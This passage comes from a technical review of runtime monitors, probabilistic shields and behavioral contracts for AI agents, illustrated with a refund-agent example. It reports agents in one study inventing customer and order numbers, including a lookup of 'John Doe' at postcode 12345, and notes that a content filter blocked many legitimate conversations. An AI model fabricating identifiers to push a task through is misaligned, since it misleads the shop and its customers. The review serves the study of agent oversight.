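| Sah and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
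| Sah and colleagues | GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |

In the GPT-OSS-20B retail runs, the judge caught 94% of forbidden actions, but almost every completed task still broke a rule, since one missed action is enough to break one. If an agent attempts ten forbidden actions and the judge catches each independently with probability 0.94, it catches all ten only 54% of the time. Most violations were invented customer or order numbers. When one customer hesitated to share personal details, an agent without a judge looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. Sah and colleagues recommend using code to check whether each number came from an earlier tool result.

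Dantas and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that blocking unsafe actions doesn't lead to safely completed tasks, and rate the certainty of that evidence as very low because it comes from a single study. The figures suggest a narrower conclusion, that blocking didn't cause the low rate of safe completion, since the agents completed almost nothing within the rules even without it. Blocking raised the rate by at most four percentage points and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

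Stronger models seem to make better use of a refusal. Kamath and colleagues found that Agent-C raised the share of tasks completed within the rules from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. These systems also check rules with code, so the model's strength may not be the only reason. Agents also don't always recover from a block. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, ContrAgent reduced the share of permitted goals reached from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving the explanation for a block.

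For the refund agent, the effect depends on how often the monitor blocks correct payments and what happens after a block. Suppose the monitor blocks every payment attempted before verification but also mistakenly blocks 5% of correct ones. If a mistaken block sends the request back to R and the next attempt is independent of the first, the probability of a refund within four steps is 0.966, which still meets the guarantee. But a monitor that follows fixed rules will usually block the same payment again. If those requests are never paid, the probability falls to 0.931, below both the required 0.95 and the 0.960 achieved without a monitor.

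## Intervening on predicted failure and repairing missed outcomes

A request in the refund chain starts with a 0.960 probability of reaching D in time. If it is still in R with two steps left, that probability has fallen to 0.855. The agent hasn't broken any rule, and most such requests still succeed, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.90 would now raise an alert.

A request can reach this point through two timeouts (R, R, R) or through a payment attempt that returns it to R (R, V, R). Together these traces account for 4.2% of requests. If the monitor passes these requests to an employee who completes 98% of them in the two remaining steps, the overall probability of a timely refund rises from 0.960 to 0.965.

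The right threshold depends on what an intervention costs. If a missed refund costs the shop $40 and the employee's time costs $3, handing over a request whose current probability is s is worthwhile when

(0.98 − s) × 40 > 3, so s < 0.905.

With three steps left in R, the probability is 0.923 and the shop should wait. With two steps left, it should act.

Only about 22% of the chain's failures come after an alert. The rest are wrong payments, which the agent makes from states where the probability of success is still above 0.90. Prediction therefore helps only with failures that take several steps to develop.

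### Learning the chain from traces

*ProbGuard* applies this idea to agents whose transition probabilities are unknown. A designer first chooses predicates, and each combination of their truth values becomes an abstract state. For a household robot that must not stay out of the kitchen beyond a time limit while the stove is on, the predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed", which give at most eight abstract states. The program then estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions in recorded runs. Of 184 steps from "stove off, agent in the kitchen", 31 led to "stove on", so the estimated probability is 16.85%.

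Suppose the refund agent has attempted 30 payments from V and all of them led to D. Plain counting then estimates the probability of a wrong payment as 0, so the monitor could never predict one. ProbGuard therefore adds 1 to the count of every transition that the designer considers possible, a technique called Laplace smoothing. If D, R and W are the possible next states, the estimates become 31/33 for D and 1/33 each for R and W. A wrong payment now has an estimated probability of about 3%.

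For goals with deadlines, the method combines the chain with a countdown automaton like the one for the refund formula. As published, the automaton allows one step too many, because it moves to "violation" only on the step after the countdown reaches 0. With K = 4, it would accept the trace R, R, V, R, V, D, in which the refund arrives on the fifth step. The extra step hardly matters for a deadline of 100 steps, but it matters more for one of the traffic rules in the experiments, which has a deadline of 2.

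During a run, the monitor looks up the current abstract state and countdown, and the model checker PRISM computes the probability that the agent never reaches a violation from there. If that probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes. It can stop the agent, ask a person, or add a warning to the language model's prompt that gives the rule at risk, the current state and the transition that creates the risk. The language model can ignore the warning.

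Because of the word "never", this probability covers the whole run, so it is close to 0 from the start for an agent that handles requests all day. A refund monitor should compute the probability only for the request in progress.

### Warning times in driving

The first experiment used Apollo, a driving system made of neural networks and hand-written rules, in a simulator. The developers of ProbGuard learned a chain from 30 traces for each scenario and measured the average time between the first alert and the violation, in seconds:

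| Scenario and rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Emergency stop at a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| 4. Emergency stop at a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5. Emergency stop at a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6. No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7. Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
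| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe run, so its alarms carry no information about whether a run will fail. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, and the warnings were long enough to be useful in four scenarios but under a second in the other three. A single check takes about 0.1 seconds, and the paper suggests running one only every 0.5 to 1 seconds, so a warning of 0.01 seconds is useless.

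Every run used to calculate these warning times ended in a violation, so the times don't measure how often a car could have avoided one after the alert.

### Stopping or warning a household agent

The second experiment did test interventions. An agent built on GPT-4o mini carried out household tasks in a simulator. Each task's chain was again learned from 30 traces. When the predicted probability fell below θ, the monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

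| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behavior by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original completions. The strictest stopping rule reduced unsafe behavior by 93.60% but kept less than a fifth of the completions. In every 100 runs, it prevented 38 unsafe runs and lost 49 completed tasks.

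Warning the agent at θ = 0.9 also beat stopping it at θ = 0.5 on both measures. After a warning, the agent can turn off the stove and carry on with the task, which it can't do once stopped. Even so, about 38% of the warned runs seem to have ended safely but without completing the task, whereas the unsafe and completion rates without a monitor add up to 100%.

### How many traces a learned chain needs

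The paper gives a bound on the data needed for a trustworthy chain. In a slightly simplified form that asks for at least as much data, the number of recorded steps out of each state must be at least

(1.1 B)² × ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

Here m is the number of states, ε is the error allowed in the final probability, and δ is the chance of a larger error. B, the conditioning number, limits how much a small error in a transition probability can grow in the final result. Apart from m and the first factor, this is Hoeffding's formula for test runs. With four states, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, the bound is about 307 steps from each state.

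Errors in estimated transition probabilities grow most in chains that rarely change state. Suppose a car stays in the same abstract state on almost every control cycle, with a probability of 0.00001 per cycle of moving on safely and the same probability of committing a violation. It eventually does one or the other, so the overall probability of a violation is 0.5. If the estimated violation probability per cycle is too high by 0.00001, the computed overall probability is 0.67, and if it is too low by 0.00001, the result is 0.

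In the driving chains, the car stays in its current state on more than 99.9% of cycles, and some transitions have probabilities below 0.00001. B is therefore between 10⁷ and 10⁸, and even a four-state chain would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps from each state. Household tasks move forward from one stage to the next, so their B is only 1 to 481.

For driving, the developers therefore used plain counts without smoothing. The guarantee for plain counts requires fewer traces, between 185 and 1,016, but it covers only one property instead of all of them. The underlying theorem also concerns the probability of failure from the starting state, while a monitor needs the probability from whatever state the agent has reached.

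With 30 traces per scenario, the driving chains don't meet even the bound that requires fewer traces. The household chains don't meet theirs either, since they would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The developers acknowledge this and present the experiments as evidence that the monitor is useful with little data. That is a fair reading of the household results, but it means θ is a setting to tune rather than a probability anyone can rely on. Meeting the bound still wouldn't be enough for refunds, because with an error of up to 0.1, an estimate of 0.855 could mean a true value of 0.955.

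Collecting more traces does not correct a badly chosen set of states. Suppose every timeout belongs to an outage that outlasts the deadline. After one timeout, the true probability of a timely refund is 0, but the refund chain gives 0.923 and the monitor raises no alert. After the second timeout, the monitor raises an alert, but the chain still gives 0.855. Adding a predicate for "the last call timed out" would separate these requests from new ones.

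### Probabilistic shields

A chain learned from an agent's runs describes what the agent tends to do, so it can be used to detect high risk but not to find another action that would lower it. A shield uses an MDP, which models the environment and the available actions, so it can replace a risky action with a safer one.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action's risk with that of the safest action in the same state. The risk is the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state after taking the action. The shield allows an action if

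δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is now a strictness setting between 0 and 1. In the refund MDP, the risk of a wrong payment is 0.033 if the agent verifies first and 0.10 if it pays at once. With δ = 0.5 the shield blocks paying at once, and with δ = 0.3 it allows it.

The shield was tested on the game Pac-Man and on warehouse robots. The model of the other moving objects came from observing them in small arenas. Because the model left out everything irrelevant to safety, it was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than a full one. The shielded agents learned in far fewer attempts than unshielded ones.

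A relative rule like this doesn't cap the total risk. With δ = 0.3, an agent that always pays at once makes wrong payments on 10% of requests, even if the shop's limit is 5%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee a probability limit and never interfere with a safe agent.

Their proof can be restated with refunds, where the probability of a wrong payment must be at most 0.5. Half of the requests are for cards and half are for bank transfers. The agent can pay either kind carefully, which never fails, or carelessly, which always fails. An agent that is careless with only one kind fails half the time and stays within the limit, while an agent that is careless with both always fails. When the agent chooses the careless action for a card request, the shield has no information about how it would have handled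 a transfer. Allowing the action could therefore permit an agent that always fails, and blocking it could interfere with a safe one.

A shield's design must therefore include an assumption about the runs it doesn't observe. An optimistic shield is based on the safest possible behavior in those runs. It intervenes only after the agent has used up the allowed risk, so in experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A pessimistic shield is based on the worst possible behavior, and it permitted no more than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. Heck and colleagues also build a shield step by step from recorded decisions. This shield keeps the guarantee and becomes more permissive as more decisions are recorded, but it can require a very large number of them.

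All these guarantees hold only if the model is right. Two recent methods learn the model and allow for error in its probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sets of possible transition probabilities, and guarantees safety in the true environment with high confidence while the agent is still learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a range for each probability. Its shield normally allows only actions after which the agent can stay safe for a fixed number of steps with high enough probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those nearly as safe as the safest one.

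Bhardwaj considers such a model infeasible for language-model agents in open-ended conversation. That seems right for the conversation itself, but a refund has few stages, so a shop could model what happens when the agent verifies or pays.

### Contracts with time for repair

The contracts in Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* need no such model and also cover what happens after a violation. A contract lists preconditions, invariants on the state, constraints on actions, and corrective actions. Each invariant or action constraint is either hard, such as never revealing personal data, or soft, such as keeping a professional tone. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract over a session of T steps if, given that the preconditions hold at the start:

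1. With probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every step.
2. With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that hold drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

If "low" means that the share is below 1 − δ, the second part is

P≥p[G(low → F≤k ¬low)].

This is a goal of reactive maintenance with a deadline. Both parts are per-run guarantees, so they mean little without T.

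The tolerance δ can leave a lasting violation unrepaired. With ten soft constraints and δ = 0.1, breaking one constraint leaves the share of satisfied constraints at exactly 0.9, which isn't "low". The agent can break that constraint for the whole session without having to repair it.

### What recovery does to the probability

Bhardwaj claims that recovery turns an exponential decline in compliance into a linear one. Suppose an agent complies at each step with probability q, independently, and a repair succeeds with probability r after a violation. Without repairs, the agent complies for T steps with probability qᵀ. With repairs, the probability that every violation gets repaired is at least

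1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r).

For q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and T = 100, the two values are 0.366 and 0.95.

The improvement is real, but the change of shape isn't. A step fails for good with probability (1 − q)(1 − r). If repairs at different steps are independent too, the exact result is

(1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))ᵀ,

which is still exponential. The linear formula is a union bound on it, and the same bound without repairs is 1 − T(1 − q), which is just as linear.

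In the example, repair lowers the rate of lasting failures from 1% to 0.05% per step. The probability of no lasting failure is then 0.951 after 100 steps and 0.368 after 2,000, so it falls about twenty times more slowly than without repair. At 2,000 steps the linear bound is 0 and no longer useful.

A second theorem concerns "drift", a score from 0 to 1 that combines broken constraints with changes in how often the agent takes each action. It assumes that drift grows at a steady rate α, that the contract reduces it at a rate of γ times its current value, and that random noise is added. Drift then settles at an average of α/γ. Because the theorem assumes that contracts reduce drift, it can't show that they do. The paper's condition γ > α guarantees only that the average is below 1, the score's maximum.

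### Contracts for several agents

For one agent that passes its work to another, the paper lists four conditions under which their contracts combine:

- **Interface:** the first agent's output has a type that the second accepts.
- **Assumptions:** the first agent's postcondition, together with a condition on the handoff, implies the second agent's precondition.
- **Permissions:** the second agent's contract doesn't forbid anything that the first agent's contract allows.
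- **Recovery:** after any repair by the first agent, the second agent's precondition holds.

The first two conditions are versions of Hoare's composition rule. The other two are new and too strict as written. A shop would normally let the refund agent make payments and forbid the bookkeeping agent from making them, but this division violates the third condition. The fourth fails if the refund agent repairs a rude message before paying the refund, because the bookkeeping agent's precondition is a completed refund.

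To combine probabilities, the paper adds a fifth condition, that the second agent's success doesn't depend on how the first one worked, given a good handoff. The levels of the agents and handoffs then multiply. Five agents at 0.95 with four handoffs at 0.98 give

0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.714.

To reach 0.95 for the whole chain, each of the nine factors would have to be about 0.994.

The 0.714 isn't the probability that the five agents finish the job, because Bhardwaj defines an agent's postcondition as the set of final states in which all its invariants hold. An invariant must hold from the start, when the customer hasn't been paid, so "the customer has been credited" can't be one. A refund agent that does nothing could therefore satisfy every invariant, and with them its postcondition. The designer could add the invariant "if the session is over, the customer has been credited", or put the outcome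 into the handoff condition, but the framework doesn't require either.

### The 1,980 sessions

In the evaluation, language models gave financial advice in 1,980 sessions, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply met the constraints. The main experiment compared seven models with and without a contract, in 30 sessions of six turns each. Adding a contract put the rules in the model's prompt and had a monitor ask the model to rewrite replies that broke soft constraints.

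In the main result, agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. The agents without contracts had no monitor running, so they couldn't have detected any. Applying the same evaluator to their recorded sessions afterwards is a fairer test, and it found only 0.00 to 0.30 violations per session.

The experiment doesn't show that contracts improved soft compliance. Bhardwaj argues that contracts reveal violations that were already occurring. But if the evaluator applied the same rules to both groups, agents with contracts broke far more of them, and if it didn't, the two groups' numbers aren't comparable.

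With the contract, the average share of hard constraints that held rose from 83.8% to 88.2% for Mistral Large 3 and from 91.4% to 94.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, but did not change significantly for the other five models. The monitor logged hard violations but never repaired them, so the rules in the prompt may explain the gains. These averages also fall well short of the hard guarantee, which allows no violations in a session. Mistral Large 3 still averaged 4.23 hard violations per session with the contract.

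In longer sessions of 12 turns, repairs succeeded every time for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, half the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% of the time for Mistral Large 3. GPT-5.2 still averaged 15.7 soft violations per session, so a successful repair didn't stop it from breaking a rule again. Its drift score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the twelfth. The score was still rising when the test ended, so it doesn't show where drift would settle, although the paper treats it as evidence that drift is bounded. The paper also gives no drift score for agents without contracts.

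In another experiment, removing the recovery mechanism lowered the paper's overall reliability score by about 0.2, while soft compliance, hard compliance, drift and the number of soft violations stayed exactly the same for all four models. The score fell because its recovery term fell. The identical results on the other measures are surprising, since the paper describes the sessions as independent.

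By default, the accompanying software reports soft violations but repairs nothing until the developer supplies the corrective actions, so it does less than the setup used in the experiments. The contracts can also conflict with other safeguards. Words such as "prohibited" in the contract prompts led Azure's default content filter to block 40–60% of legitimate conversations, so the main experiments used a less restrictive filter.

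### Failures that repair can't undo

In the refund chain, 4.0% of requests miss the four-step deadline. About 0.8% of all requests are still open at that point, and the agent can keep working on them. Most of these reach D within two more steps, which raises the probability of a refund within six steps to 0.967. The shop could also promise a refund within six steps with probability at least 0.96. A refund in step five or six counts toward this second promise but not the original one.

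The other 3.3 points are wrong payments, and whether the shop can repair them depends on the bank. If the shop could recall half of its wrong payments and reopen the requests, the probability of an eventual refund would rise from 0.967 to 0.983. The recalled payments would still violate the invariant G ¬W, which forbids even a temporary wrong payment.

Some effects have no reverse action. Once the agent has emailed a customer's bank details to a stranger, it can apologise and warn the customer, but the stranger still has the details. A rule against such emails has to block the message before it is sent.

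Repair also starts only after someone notices the failure. If the payment records list a wrong account as the right one, the monitor finds D when the true state is W, and no repair starts. A repair can do harm too. If the first payment may have gone through and the bank's record isn't available, a late refund is safer than a second payment.
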